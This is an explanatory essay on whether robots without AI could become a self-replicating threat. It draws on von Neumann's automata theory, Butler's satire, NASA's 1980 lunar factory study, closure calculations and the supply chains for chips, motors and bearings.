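# Whether robots that build other robots without AI could become a self-replicating threat

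## What the question means

A self-replicating machine builds a working copy of itself, which can then build another. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such a machine in the late 1940s, and engineers later proposed self-replicating factories for the seashore, deserts and the Moon. The appeal is that a few machines soon become many, but people fear that nobody could then stop them. Weeds and bacteria multiply and do damage with no intelligence, so the question is whether robots that build other robots could also become a threat without artificial intelligence (AI).

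The question could refer to either mass production or self-replication. In mass production, an intelligent producer, such as an AI system that runs a group of factories, builds large numbers of simple robots. These robots follow fixed programs and cannot build anything like themselves. In self-replication, machines that follow fixed programs build more machines of the same sort, which then build others, and none of them needs to be intelligent.

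```
Mass production            Self-replication

intelligent maker          maker without AI
 ├─ robot                   ├─ maker
 ├─ robot                   │   ├─ maker ...
 ├─ robot                   │   └─ maker ...
 └─ robot                   └─ maker
                                ├─ maker ...
                                └─ maker ...
```

The mass-production tree can grow very wide, but it has only one generation of offspring. If someone shuts down the maker at the top, it builds no more robots, though the ones already built remain a problem. In the self-replication tree, destroying the machine at the top changes little once it has offspring, because each of them builds offspring of its own.

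*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study that sketched a self-copying factory for the Moon, draws the same contrast in terms of fertility. It describes a machine that can build whatever its instructions specify. The machine might make any number of "sterile" machines without much consequence, but if it once makes a duplicate of itself that also carries the program for making duplicates, the process can become "explosive". The step from one tree to the other may therefore be quite small. If an intelligent producer built even one fertile machine that had no AI, and then lost interest or broke down, self-replication would continue without it.

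A machine can copy itself and make other goods at the same time. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, call such machines "maker-replicators". A flock of hens is a familiar example, since it produces both eggs to eat and more hens.

### The terms

Here, AI means software that perceives a situation nobody scripted and chooses how to respond. A driverless taxi that finds a mattress in its lane and works out a way round it is using AI. A washing machine that weighs the laundry and picks a cycle is not, because an engineer specified all its choices in advance. The same is true of any fixed program, even one with a million branches. A robot without AI may therefore have sensors, a computer and a great deal of software, but it has no way to deal with a case its programmers left out.

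A machine or set of machines self-replicates when it produces another that can do the same. Anything that does this is a replicator, including a dandelion or a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The definition includes sets of machines because a factory might copy itself as a whole even if no single machine in it could. Similarly, honeybee colonies regularly split in two, although no bee can found a colony alone.

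It is harder to say how much a replicator has to do for itself. John Kemeny, a mathematician whose 1955 article the NASA team quoted, wrote that if reproduction meant making something out of nothing, no machine could reproduce, and neither could a human being. A living organism makes another like itself out of the inert matter around it. But the materials around a machine may already be partly or almost fully assembled. The NASA team imagined a long row of finished industrial robots, all but the first missing a single fuse. The first robot picks a fuse off a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up and can do the same for the next in the row.

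These robots technically meet the definition of reproduction, although others did nearly all the work before the first robot moved. The team's example of the opposite extreme is a machine that could copy itself from a hot gas of mixed atoms. Humans fall in between, because they need a planet that already has food and air. Self-replication is therefore a matter of degree, and judging a claim that a robot has "reproduced" requires knowing what it started from.

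A maker is a robot or factory that can build robots. A product robot is a robot that comes out of a maker and cannot build robots itself. They are related like a toaster factory and its toasters. The factory makes toasters but not other factories, and the toasters cannot make factories either. A maker, however, may or may not be able to build another maker. The NASA team rejected the general claim that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. Some people have based that claim on examples such as an assembly line, which can build cars even though cars cannot build an assembly line.

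The distinction between automated and autonomous systems causes the most confusion. An automated system runs without human hands in normal operation, but people set it up, supply it, repair it and correct it. An autonomous system runs with no people at all, even when supplies fail, parts break or something unforeseen happens. In an automated car factory, robots weld the bodies, but people order the steel and step in when a welding arm jams. A weed in the factory's car park is an autonomous replicator. Nobody planted it or waters it, and if a tyre crushes it, it may grow back from the root.

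Engineers often use "autonomous" more loosely. NASA's systems engineering glossary defines automation as giving functions to machines rather than to humans, and autonomy by where decisions and control lie within a system or across its boundary. By that definition a system can be autonomous to some extent, which is useful for designing a spacecraft but can mislead someone assessing a threat. The 1980 team, for instance, described its lunar factory as "autonomous" in one place and as "remotely controlled" in another. By the strict definition, a factory that depends on people on Earth for its control is only automated.

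Closure is the share of its parts, energy and control that a system can provide for itself. Engineers usually give it as a percentage, either of the system's mass or of the number of its parts. A smallholding that grows all its food except salt has a closure of perhaps 99 per cent by weight, but it still depends on getting salt from outside. Engineers call a component that a replicator needs but cannot make a vitamin part. The name comes from the vitamins in food, which the body needs in tiny amounts and mostly cannot make. For a robot, the obvious example is a microchip.

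The doubling time is the time in which a population of makers doubles. If duckweed covers one square metre of a pond on Monday and two on Thursday, its doubling time is three days. A broadcast architecture is a design in which replicators store no building instructions and stop when an outside signal stops. Living things and most published designs for replicators instead carry a complete set of plans on board. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) points out that this is not logically necessary.

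### Butler's clover

The idea that machines might breed is older than computers. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, raised it in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the newspaper The Press. He later developed the idea in three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

In the letter, Butler thought that machines would one day rule the world, but he conceded that for the time being they depended entirely on people to continue their species. He listed the services people would go on providing: attending at the birth of new machines, feeding them, treating them when they were sick, and burying the dead or turning their corpses into new machines. Though written as a joke, the list covers assembly, supply, repair and recycling, which are most of what a replicator would have to do for itself.

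*Erewhon* contains a fictional treatise with the argument that machines already have a reproductive system, even though people must build them. Red clover cannot set seed unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, but we still say that clover has a reproductive system, which includes the bee. By the same reasoning, the people who build engines are part of the engines' reproductive system.

Butler was right that reproduction with help is still reproduction. I think he was also right that the helper need not intend to help. A bee visits clover for nectar and a manufacturer builds machines for profit, yet both clover and machines can become numerous without anyone intending it. Looking only for machines that copy themselves unaided would miss most of the growth in machinery since Butler's time.

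The argument leaves open the possibility that the helpers will stop. Clover sets no seed without bees, and machines that need human workers to build more of them stop multiplying when the workers leave. Butler had allowed for this in 1863, when he wrote that if mankind ceased to exist the machines would be very badly off. Unlike bees, people can also notice that a kind of machine is doing harm and refuse to build more of it.

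Butler thought people would not want to stop serving the machines, because the interests of the two had become inseparable. His letter ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this proves impossible, the mischief is already done. He was writing satire, but the difficulty is real, since people may put off shutting down machinery they rely on. Still, they would be reluctant to stop rather than unable to, because an automated line of machines continues only while people choose to serve it, whereas an autonomous line would continue whatever they chose.

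### Four conditions for a self-replicating threat

For machines to be a threat because they replicate, four things have to be true of them together.

1. The offspring can build offspring. A copy needs both the equipment for building and the instructions, and if either is missing the line ends with it, as a line of horses and donkeys ends with the mule. Product robots fail this condition by definition. They may still be dangerous, but the danger then lies in their numbers and in the aims of whoever makes them, so it needs a separate assessment.

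2. Supplies come from the surroundings, or the machines can seize them. The robots with the missing fuses meet the condition about offspring and fail here, because they stop as soon as the row of finished robots runs out. Seizure is a real possibility in nature. A virus that infects bacteria has no machinery for reading its own genes or for manufacturing anything. It puts its DNA into a bacterium, and the bacterium's machinery makes new viruses until the cell bursts. A replicator with low closure could in principle live off human industry in a similar way, by taking parts, power or factory time. Its dependence on outside supplies protects people only if they can actually withhold them.

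3. Faults are dealt with without people. A fault, in NASA's glossary, is the physical or logical cause that explains a failure, and managing faults includes detecting, diagnosing and recovering from them. This is where the words "without AI" matter most, because breakdowns are a common source of situations that nobody scripted. Repair is not the only solution, however. As Freitas and Gilbreath note, seed-bearing plants scatter vast numbers of minimal offspring, and enough of them land in a good spot by chance. Machines could tolerate failure in the same way if copies were cheap. Suppose a maker builds ten copies before it wears out. If one copy in ten works, the population merely holds steady, and if two in ten work, it doubles with each generation.

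4. Growth outruns the efforts to stop it, while doing harm. Yeast in a jar of sourdough grows fast and hurts nobody. Bindweed does hurt a flower bed, but a gardener who pulls it up faster than it spreads has a chore and not much more. Whether machines would be any worse depends on their doubling time, on how soon people notice them, and on how quickly people can then remove the machines or cut off what they live on. It depends also on what the machines consume or damage in the meantime, which can be serious even if their growth later stops by itself.

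## How a machine can copy itself without intelligence

A machine that copies itself needs a plan to build from, and its offspring needs the same plan. This seems to lead to an endless regress. Suppose the walls of a workshop hold drawings of everything in it, for use in building a second workshop. The drawings are also in the workshop, so they must include a drawing of themselves, which must include a smaller drawing of itself, and so on. Without a way to avoid this regress, no machine could hold a full plan of itself.

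In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann explained how a machine could copy itself. He gave a fuller account at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited and published after von Neumann's death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir among an unlimited supply of loose parts. He thought that roughly a dozen kinds of part would be enough, including switches that process signals, rigid girders, a "muscle" that contracts when it receives a signal, and tools that weld parts together or cut them apart. When a loose part drifts against the machine, the machine tests it by sending a signal into it. A switch passes the signal on, a girder does not, and a muscle contracts. The machine can sense its surroundings this way without AI because its designer has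 scripted every test and response.

The machine consists of three units and a plan:

- The constructor builds whatever a plan specifies, by catching the right parts and joining them in the right order.
- The copier duplicates any plan.
- The controller switches the other two units on and off in a fixed order and cuts the finished machine loose.
- The plan is a chain of girders that lists the building steps in binary code. A side girder at a joint stands for 1, and a bare joint stands for 0.

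The plan describes the three units but not itself. The copier makes the offspring's plan by duplicating the chain joint by joint, without carrying out any of the steps. Similarly, the workshop's drawings would not need to include a drawing of themselves if the workshop had a photocopier. The machine uses the same chain twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy.

A sentence can work in the same way:

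> Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instructions in this sentence produces the same sentence. The words in quotation marks are the plan. The result contains them twice, once as a command and once as a quotation, so they don't need to contain a quotation of themselves.

In the 1948 version, one full cycle goes like this:

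1. The parent starts with a constructor, a copier, a controller and a plan of all three.
2. The controller starts the constructor. It takes the first step in the plan, waits until a suitable part drifts by, fixes the part in place and goes on to the next step. It ends up with a second set of the three units, which has an empty slot for a plan.
3. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second chain and puts it in the slot.
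4. The controller cuts the new machine loose. Parent and offspring are now alike, and each can begin again at step 1.

In the 1949 version, the copier works first, and both the copier and the constructor use up the plan they read. The copier turns one plan into two. The constructor uses up one of these to build the offspring, which receives the other, leaving the parent with none. Only the offspring can then reproduce, so the number of machines able to reproduce stays at one. Burks pointed out that if the copier makes three plans instead of two, both machines can reproduce. This small change to a fixed routine can make the number of reproducing machines grow.

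The scheme avoids circularity because the constructor and the copier can handle any plan, so a designer can finish them before anyone writes the plan of this particular machine. The plan can also be larger than the machine it describes. In a later model, von Neumann replaced the reservoir with a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. A machine that fills a rectangle of N squares then needs a plan of at least 2N + 12 squares, because the plan gives a number for every square and puts a comma between the numbers. A copier of fixed size can duplicate a plan of any length because it only has to work its way along the plan.

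Von Neumann also explained why the machine does not simply inspect and copy its own body. To inspect a part, the copier has to prod it and see how it responds. Prodding a live machine may set off other parts and change what the copier is trying to record, whereas prodding a chain of girders does not change it.

None of the three units can reproduce alone. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (Shirt-Ediss, 2016), a thesis on the origin of cells, describes what happens when one is missing. Without a constructor, nothing new appears. Without a copier, the parent builds a complete body that has no instructions and never does anything. Without a controller, nothing coordinates the building with the copying.

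Living cells also both interpret and copy their DNA. As Freitas and Merkle note, ribosomes correspond to the constructor and build proteins from the genetic instructions, while the enzyme DNA polymerase corresponds to the copier and duplicates the DNA without interpreting it.

The scheme can do more than replicate. If the plan also describes another machine, such as a pump, the parent builds a pump along with each offspring, which makes it a maker-replicator. Von Neumann wanted this versatility because he hoped to explain how organisms become more complex over generations. According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he considered self-replication alone trivial, since even crystals do it, and said that his scheme was not the simplest way to achieve it. Freitas and Merkle quote the researcher Barry McMullin, who calls a constructor that can build anything "absurdly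 overkill" for replication alone. McMullin adds that ensuring such a constructor can build itself is not trivial.

Such a machine would still be large. Von Neumann had no good estimate but guessed that a machine would need millions of parts to build its equal. Freitas and Merkle report Kemeny's lower figures of at least 32,000 parts and a plan of 150,000 bits, each a single 0 or 1.

### A mechanical version in simulation

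*Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) works out much of the scheme using small cubes and no onboard computer. There are five kinds of cube. Simple cubes are plain building material, and dissolvable cubes are temporary padding. Gluers stick neighbouring cubes together. Movers push things by expanding to twice their length at set times. Sorters have ridges that stop some cubes and let others slide past, depending on the grooves in those cubes' undersides. Movers, gluers and sorters each come in several versions, so Lano counts at least eight types of cube and thinks it would be hard to manage with fewer than 16.

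Each of Lano's machines does one job, and all of them work by shape and timing. The plan is a tape with bumps that stand for 0s and 1s. Small carriers, each loaded with one type of cube, press against the tape in random order. The machine pushes out any carrier that does not fit the bumps. When a carrier fits, it latches on, the tape moves forward and a mover knocks the cube off the carrier. The cubes come out in the order encoded on the tape, and another machine glues them into rows, the rows into sheets and the sheets into a solid object. The machines can even count without a computer, as in one device where a lever cannot move until two cubes have arrived and pushed an obstacle out of its way.

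With eight types of cube, the full set has 19 machines. Seven sort loose cubes and eight reload empty carriers. The other four make sticks for new tape, copy the tape, read it and build. Each machine has about 120 cubes, so the set has about 2,280. Lano estimates the tape at 72,960 cubes. He assumes that each instruction takes up eight cubes of tape, so if each cube in the machines needs one instruction, the tape would need only 18,240. Either way, the tape is far bigger than the machines, as it is on von Neumann's grid.

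Fifteen of the 19 machines serve only to get the right cube to the right place. They are needed even in Lano's simplified world, which has no gravity, viscosity or rotation, and where glued cubes never come apart and clean cubes never run out. Sorting is also slow. A cube that arrives in a random orientation has a one in six chance of lying on the correct side and then a one in four chance of facing the right way, so the sorters recognise only about 4 per cent of cubes at the first attempt.

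Lano simulated the machines one at a time. He did not show how to arrange them, how material gets from one to the next or how they come together in working order, and he only sketched how to start and stop them. He built no physical machine and did not demonstrate a complete cycle of replication even on a computer, so his results do not establish his conclusion that self-replication is "within the reach of current technology". Von Neumann had given the controller little to do beyond switching, tying and cutting, but Lano found that it appears to be significantly more complex. He also names jamming as one of the biggest problems, because the machines depend on one another and a single jam can stop them all.

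### Replication compared with intelligence

If a fixed routine is enough for replication, replicators might be much easier to build than AI. Freitas and Merkle argued in 2004 that they are much easier, by comparing how much information each needs.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Simplest software replicators | 16 to 808 |
| Mechanical, software and biological replicators in general | at most 10² to 10¹² |
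| Human genome | 6 × 10⁹, perhaps under 10⁸ if compressed |
| Human brain, counting only what a person can consciously recall | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| Human brain, at one bit per connection between nerve cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |

They also compared computing speeds, putting the equivalent of a human mind at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. An artificial red blood cell, a tiny medical robot that exists only as a design, might need about 1,000 operations per second, and robots that repair cells might need up to a billion. This is weaker evidence because these robots are designed to carry gases or mend tissue, and building another robot may take more computing.

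Freitas and Merkle concluded that people would probably build basic general-purpose replicators long before they could build an AI, and that at least the first generations would have no AI on board. They wrote that adding AI would make a replicator much harder to design and increase the risks to public safety. They also cited the history of life as support. The first replicators may have appeared about 0.8 billion years after the Earth formed, and human-level intelligence took more than 3.5 billion years longer.

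Freitas and Merkle expected self-replicating machines to be well ahead by the time AI came close to equalling a human being. In the physical world, the reverse has happened. AI systems now hold conversations, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, but nobody has built a machine that makes complete copies of itself from raw materials. The prediction about timing has therefore failed there, even if today's AI is not yet equal to a human being, which people still dispute. It was right about software, where viruses and worms of a few kilobytes were spreading long before AI was good at much.

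One reason for the failure is that memory and computing became cheap. A disk that holds 10¹³ bits is now an ordinary purchase, so a project that needs many bits is not necessarily difficult. The comparison with evolution was also misleading. Natural selection works only on things that reproduce, so replicators had to come before brains, but engineers can build the two in either order.

Freitas and Merkle's bit counts for replicators and intelligence aren't comparable, because they counted the instructions for building a replicator but the amount of information a brain can store. The human genome contains the instructions for building a brain, so if we count instructions in both cases, an intelligent being needs no more than a few billion bits, which is well within their range for replicators.

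AI arrived before physical replicators, so the builders of a replicator could now put AI in it or use AI to control it remotely. They could also use AI to design a replicator that has none. Builders may still leave AI out because of the drawbacks Freitas and Merkle saw in adding it, but we can no longer assume that the first replicators will lack AI on the grounds that it is unavailable.

### What a short plan leaves out

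In general, the more a machine's surroundings provide, the shorter its plan for copying itself can be. A 16-bit program can copy itself only because the computer it runs on supplies a processor to carry out commands, memory for the copy and steady power. The NASA team's row of robots with missing fuses is a mechanical example. An industrial robot is a complicated machine, but the plan it follows here is only "Pick up a fuse and plug it into your neighbour."

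The same is true of living things. Freitas and Merkle note that just under 10¹⁰ bits of genetic information can describe a human body, although a record of the body's raw structure would be at least a hundred billion times longer. They attribute the gap to redundancy in the body's design. Von Neumann suspected that a gene contains only general cues. A genome can be so short because it doesn't have to specify how proteins fold, which follows from physics, or how to make a womb, which the mother already has.

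Von Neumann's scheme proves that, in principle, a machine can replicate without intelligence if it already has suitable parts, a source of energy and orderly surroundings. He told his audience in Illinois that by starting from ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and that it might be the more important half. His switches and muscles would be hard to manufacture, and nothing in the scheme makes them. He also left out fuel and energy, and perhaps intended to add a battery later as another ready-made part.

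The need for order is easier to overlook. In the reservoir, all girders are identical, one simple test identifies each part, and nothing rusts, bends or gets in the way. A fixed program can work there because its designer knows in advance everything that can happen. Von Neumann did not think real machines could count on such predictability. In another of the Illinois lectures, he said that describing only what a machine does in completely defined situations misses an important part of the problem, because no practical machine is fully reliable. The best a designer can do is make most failures non-fatal.

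A random change in the part of the plan that describes the constructor, copier or controller will usually leave the next generation unable to reproduce. The plan is relatively easy to protect, because it is made of 0s and 1s, and a designer can add extra digits that reveal errors. Building is harder to check, because a weld can go wrong in more ways than a digit can. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, von Neumann said that a second machine could watch the first and perhaps correct its mistakes, but that nothing would then be checking the second machine, and adding a third would leave the third unchecked.

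Bacteria replicate without intelligence, even in mud, which looks disordered. But a bacterium works with molecules, and all glucose molecules are the same, so an enzyme that fits one will fit the others. The sorting that takes up most of Lano's machinery therefore happens through chemistry. A robot that looks for parts in a scrapyard would find brackets bent in different ways. To build there without AI, it would have to melt down the scrap and make uniform parts, or rely on someone to deliver them.

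## Making every part from raw material

Melting down scrap takes a furnace, and a replicator that uses one must be able to build another. The second furnace needs a heatproof lining, a power supply and a temperature control, and making each of these takes machines. Von Neumann's machine avoided the problem because it floated in a reservoir of finished parts. A replicator that starts from soil, ore or scrap has to make everything itself or get help.

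Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into three kinds:

- With matter closure, a system can turn the materials around it into every part it contains and put the parts together.
- With energy closure, it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do this work.
- With information closure, it can direct every step.

A fully closed system still takes in ore and sunlight, but it collects them itself. If any kind of closure is incomplete, replication stops unless someone supplies what is missing. For example, a lunar factory might make all its own metal and electricity but still depend on operators on Earth to steer its robots.

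Nothing in physics or logic rules out full closure. Freitas and Merkle quote the systems engineer George Friedman, who observed that all the factories in the United States together can evidently produce more factories, since the existing ones must have come from somewhere. But his example is a whole economy with millions of workers, and American factories also buy parts from abroad. Nobody knows how small a set of machines could be and still make every machine in the set.

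Henry Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit, which he began building in 1918, came close to making a complex product entirely from raw materials. Ford's own mines, quarries, mills and plantations supplied ore, coal, timber and rubber, which the works turned into steel, glass, tyres and cars. Freitas and Merkle rate it as nearly 100 per cent closed for parts. But the works made cars, and to replicate it would have had to make another River Rouge, including the blast furnaces, the presses and the 100 miles of railway inside the site.

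Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as proof that 100 per cent information closure is possible. But viruses copy themselves in the orderly environment of a computer, whereas a factory has to keep working when a mould cracks or dust clogs a conveyor.

### The lunar factory of 1980

Later writers compare their proposals with the lunar factory that the NASA team sketched in 1980. In the plan, a spacecraft lands a "seed" of 100 tonnes on the Moon. Robots spend a year unpacking it into a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. The factory then makes 100 tonnes of its own components each year, enough for one copy.

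The team chose 100 tonnes and one year as trial values. It thought NASA could deliver roughly 100 tonnes to the Moon, and a year was convenient for the calculations. It then estimated the mass of each subsystem to see whether the total came to about 100 tonnes.

| Subsystem | Job | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Tell the mobile robots where they are | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs | 12 |
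| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level the ground | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Separate soil into useful elements and compounds | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Fabrication | Make parts | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly | Store parts, build machines and repair them | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Central computer | Schedule and control everything | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supply electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63.1 to 145.6 |

The description of the whole factory, with its maps and programs, came to about 272 billion bits, which is little by today's standards.

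The team also wanted the computer to respond instantly to "emergencies and other unexpected events", which was harder than storage, so the fully autonomous version of the factory needed AI. The team described another version that workers on Earth operated by remote control, and a third in which the computer handled routine work under human supervision.

The team proposed to work toward the full design in four phases. In the first, a robot would build a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy would have to build another to prove that it could reproduce too. In the second phase, the robot would also build other products. In the third it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and in the fourth only soil and ore. The team expected the last two phases to be much harder than the first two, because the robot would also have to copy the machines that make the parts and prepare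 the metal.

### Three tests for every part

A closed factory must be able to make every kind of part it contains, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that can cut screws meets the first requirement for screws. If it contains 50,000 screws, it fails the second unless it has the metal and tools to make another 50,000, and it fails the third if cutting them takes three years instead of the planned one.

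*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study, applies the tests roughly to a robot that casts parts in plaster moulds. If an average part weighs 0.1 kilograms, a 100-tonne seed has about a million parts. If the seed has about a thousand parts of each kind, it has about a thousand kinds, and a library with one sample of each weighs only 100 kilograms. The robot makes a mould by pressing a sample into wet plaster, or by carving it if there is no sample. The factory then pours in molten aluminium.

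The appendix assumes that the robot can prepare moulds for 100 parts at a time. To make a million parts in a year, it must complete 10,000 batches, which leaves 52 minutes for each batch and about 30 seconds for each part. The estimate is cautious in one respect, since the average car part weighs about 0.5 kilograms. If its parts were that heavy, the seed would have only 200,000 parts and the robot would have more than two and a half minutes for each.

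Testing whether the factory could make all its own parts would require a complete list of them and a way to make each one. The appendix estimates that this would take tens of thousands of working hours even for the simplest system, and does not attempt it. It argues instead that most machines consist of similar parts, such as bolts, shafts, wheels, springs and pipes, and that four processes could make nearly all of them: casting in plaster, depositing metal vapour in thin sheets, drawing molten rock into fibres, and cutting with a laser. This makes it plausible that the factory could make its own ordinary mechanical parts, but does not demonstrate it.

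When a part fails a test, the designer has to change the factory. The NASA team's procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. List everything in the factory.
2. Ask whether the factory can assemble, manufacture, mine, move, inspect, store, repair, control and power everything on the list.
3. Wherever the answer is no, add a machine that can do the job.
4. Put the new machine and all its parts on the list, and go back to step 2.
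5. When every answer is yes, repeat the questions for quantity and then for speed. If the factory is too slow, change the machines or allow more time.
6. Remove any machinery that the factory turns out not to need.

The fourth step causes most of the difficulty. Suppose the factory needs ball bearings, so the designer adds a grinding machine. The grinder can make its own bearings but not the abrasive wheel it needs, so the designer adds a kiln to make the wheels. The kiln then needs heating elements and a temperature sensor, which require more machines to make.

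According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the list of parts stops growing only if each kind of part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind to produce it. If the list starts with N kinds and each adds an average of k new kinds, the final number of kinds is N + kN + k²N + ... = N/(1 − k). A list of 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 if k is 0.5, and to 10,000 if k is 0.9. A small design improvement that lowers k can therefore save a great deal of machinery, especially when k is close to 1.

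Two NASA engineers, Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, argued in 1980 that the list of machines needed to make every part must be finite. Taking apart every machine in the world would yield a finite number of kinds of part, and because some machines can make several kinds, the number of machines needed would be smaller. The argument is correct, but a finite list could still contain far too many machines for a factory of 100 tonnes.

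### Getting the elements out of the soil

A factory also needs the right chemical elements, and these are seldom present in the right proportions. Freitas and Gilbreath measure the mismatch with an extraction ratio, the mass of soil that the factory must process to make one kilogram of product. For any one element, the ratio is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it that the factory manages to extract. The team set E at 0.93.

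For example, lunar soil is about 6.8 per cent aluminium. If a machine is half aluminium, R is 0.5 / (0.93 × 0.068), or about 8 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only about 14 parts per million of the soil, so if the machine is 1 per cent copper, R is about 750. The factory can get all the elements from the same soil, so the element with the highest ratio determines how much it has to dig. The NASA design makes its wires from aluminium instead of copper, so it has to dig much less soil.

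The team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process to supply every element in three different mixtures. The mixture American industry used in the 1970s, with 84 elements, would require 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A simpler mixture of 28 elements would require 1,631 kilograms, and the 18 elements in the team's own design would require 45. A 100-tonne copy would therefore take nearly 300,000 tonnes of soil with the industrial mixture and 4,500 with the team's. In all three cases, processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product would supply more than 90 per cent of the product's mass.

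The last few per cent therefore take a great deal of effort to supply, but a designer can reduce that effort by using fewer and more common elements. This result covers only raw materials, and a factory with all the silicon it needs might still be unable to make a microchip.

### What 96 per cent closure leaves out

Accounts of self-replicating factories often mention closure of 90 to 96 per cent, but these figures don't show that a factory could make 96 per cent of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath took them from three earlier studies of "specific nonreplicating production applications", meaning factories in space that make something other than more factories. Friedman connects the 96 per cent figure with making solar cells on the Moon.

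If a factory on the Moon could make 96 per cent of its parts by mass, supply ships would have to carry only one twenty-fifth as much, which would be excellent for a single factory. But the amount that must be shipped grows with the number of factories. If a 100-tonne seed doubles ten times, it becomes 1,024 seeds with a total mass of 102,400 tonnes, so replication has added 102,300 tonnes. The table shows how much of that must come from outside.

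| Closure by mass | Imports over ten doublings (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10,230 |
| 96 per cent | 4,092 |
| 99 per cent | 1,023 |
| 99.9 per cent | 102 |

Even at 99.9 per cent self-sufficiency, the imports eventually weigh more than the original seed. A population that depends on imports can keep doubling only if its suppliers double their deliveries too, so a shortage of one small part can limit the growth of the whole population.

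Percentages by mass also make the gap look easier to fill than it is. Freitas and Gilbreath's examples of vitamin parts are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are among the hardest things in the factory to make. A robot with 96 per cent of its mass in place but no bearings or controller cannot work.

### Microchips

Friedman wrote that microchips top everyone's list of vitamin parts because producing a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment. A robot needs very few chips, but a replicator that makes its own chips must also copy all that equipment.

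The NASA design did not solve this problem. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* covers only bulk parts and leaves electronics to other work, though it allows 7 tonnes for the electronics machinery. In the table of subsystems, the low estimate for the whole fabrication system is under 0.2 tonnes, so it cannot include this machinery.

Freitas and Merkle tried to quantify the difficulty. They supposed that a chip-making machine weighs several tons and contains a few ounces of chips, a ratio of about 35,000 to 1. They calculated that a machine completing one chip a minute would take 24 days to produce its own mass in chips.

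This is correct only if a chip weighs around 100 grams. At one chip a minute, a 3.5-tonne machine would then need 35,000 minutes, or 24 days, to make its own weight in chips. If each chip weighs 1 gram, it would need 3.5 million minutes, or about 6.7 years. A bare chip one centimetre square weighs only about a fifth of a gram, and at that weight the machine would need more than 30 years.

A second machine would need only a few ounces of chips, which the first could make in hours or days, so the time it takes to make its own mass in chips, 3.5 tonnes, is the wrong measure of how quickly it could be copied. The difficulty lies in making the other parts, including lenses, lamps, vacuum pumps, motors and a rigid frame, and in making the other machines a chip factory needs, such as those that purify silicon, grow crystals and etch the circuits.

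Freitas and Merkle made the calculation to argue for a different kind of replicator. They compared the chip-making machine with a microscopic robot arm that would build by placing single atoms. The arm would have about 4 million atoms in some 50 parts, and if it placed a million atoms a second, it would handle its own mass in 4 seconds. They argued that the huge difference in size between a machine and its product disappears at that scale. But the arm exists only as a design, so it doesn't solve the problem for robots made of metal.

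### Motors, bearings, gears and batteries

Besides its chips, a modern robot has other parts that are hard to make. According to RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026), actuators (the motors and gears that move the joints) account for 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a typical humanoid's parts. Sensors account for 10 to 20 per cent, computing for 10 to 15, and the structure and the battery for 5 to 10 each. RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) gives a lower share for actuators, just over 30 per cent, in robots with elaborate hands and expensive chips.

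An anonymous investor report, jpstock-reports' *Humanoid Robot BOM DD*, lists more than 28 large motors, 60 bearings, 50 position sensors and 30 force sensors in one humanoid, along with 14 precision gears of a single type. The source is weak and the numbers vary from robot to robot, but the list gives an idea of how much a robot would have to make to copy itself.

Computing looks like a minor item in these figures because chip factories spread their costs over billions of chips. A replicator that had to build its own chip factory would not have that advantage. A robot company's cost shares are therefore a poor guide to what would be hardest for a robot to make.

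Most of the motors contain permanent magnets. The strongest type is an alloy of iron, boron and neodymium. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, which are so alike chemically that refineries need hundreds of steps to separate them. A replicator could avoid permanent magnets by using induction motors, which create their magnetism with electric current and have powered many electric cars. These motors tend to be heavier for the same force, which matters more in a humanoid's arm than in a machine bolted to the floor.

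The balls in a bearing have to be round and equal in size to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. The NASA team's plaster moulds were accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre, which is a hundred times too coarse, so the factory would have to finish the balls by another method. The precision gears in robot joints often contain a thin steel cup that bends with every turn, and the cup needs good steel and accurate teeth to survive millions of turns. Batteries need purified chemicals, but a maker that stays plugged into its own solar cells can do without most batteries.

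Robot companies seldom make all these parts themselves. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of the capacity to make precision bearings at 40 per cent, Japan's at 25 and Germany's at 20. Humanoids' motors, magnets, bearings and power electronics have a lot in common with those made for the much larger electric car industry, but force and touch sensors have no such parallel, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*.

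In April 2025, China restricted the supply of parts that robot makers use by requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Elon Musk told investors later that month that the restrictions had affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. His statement is good evidence of a problem at one company, though it comes from the company itself.

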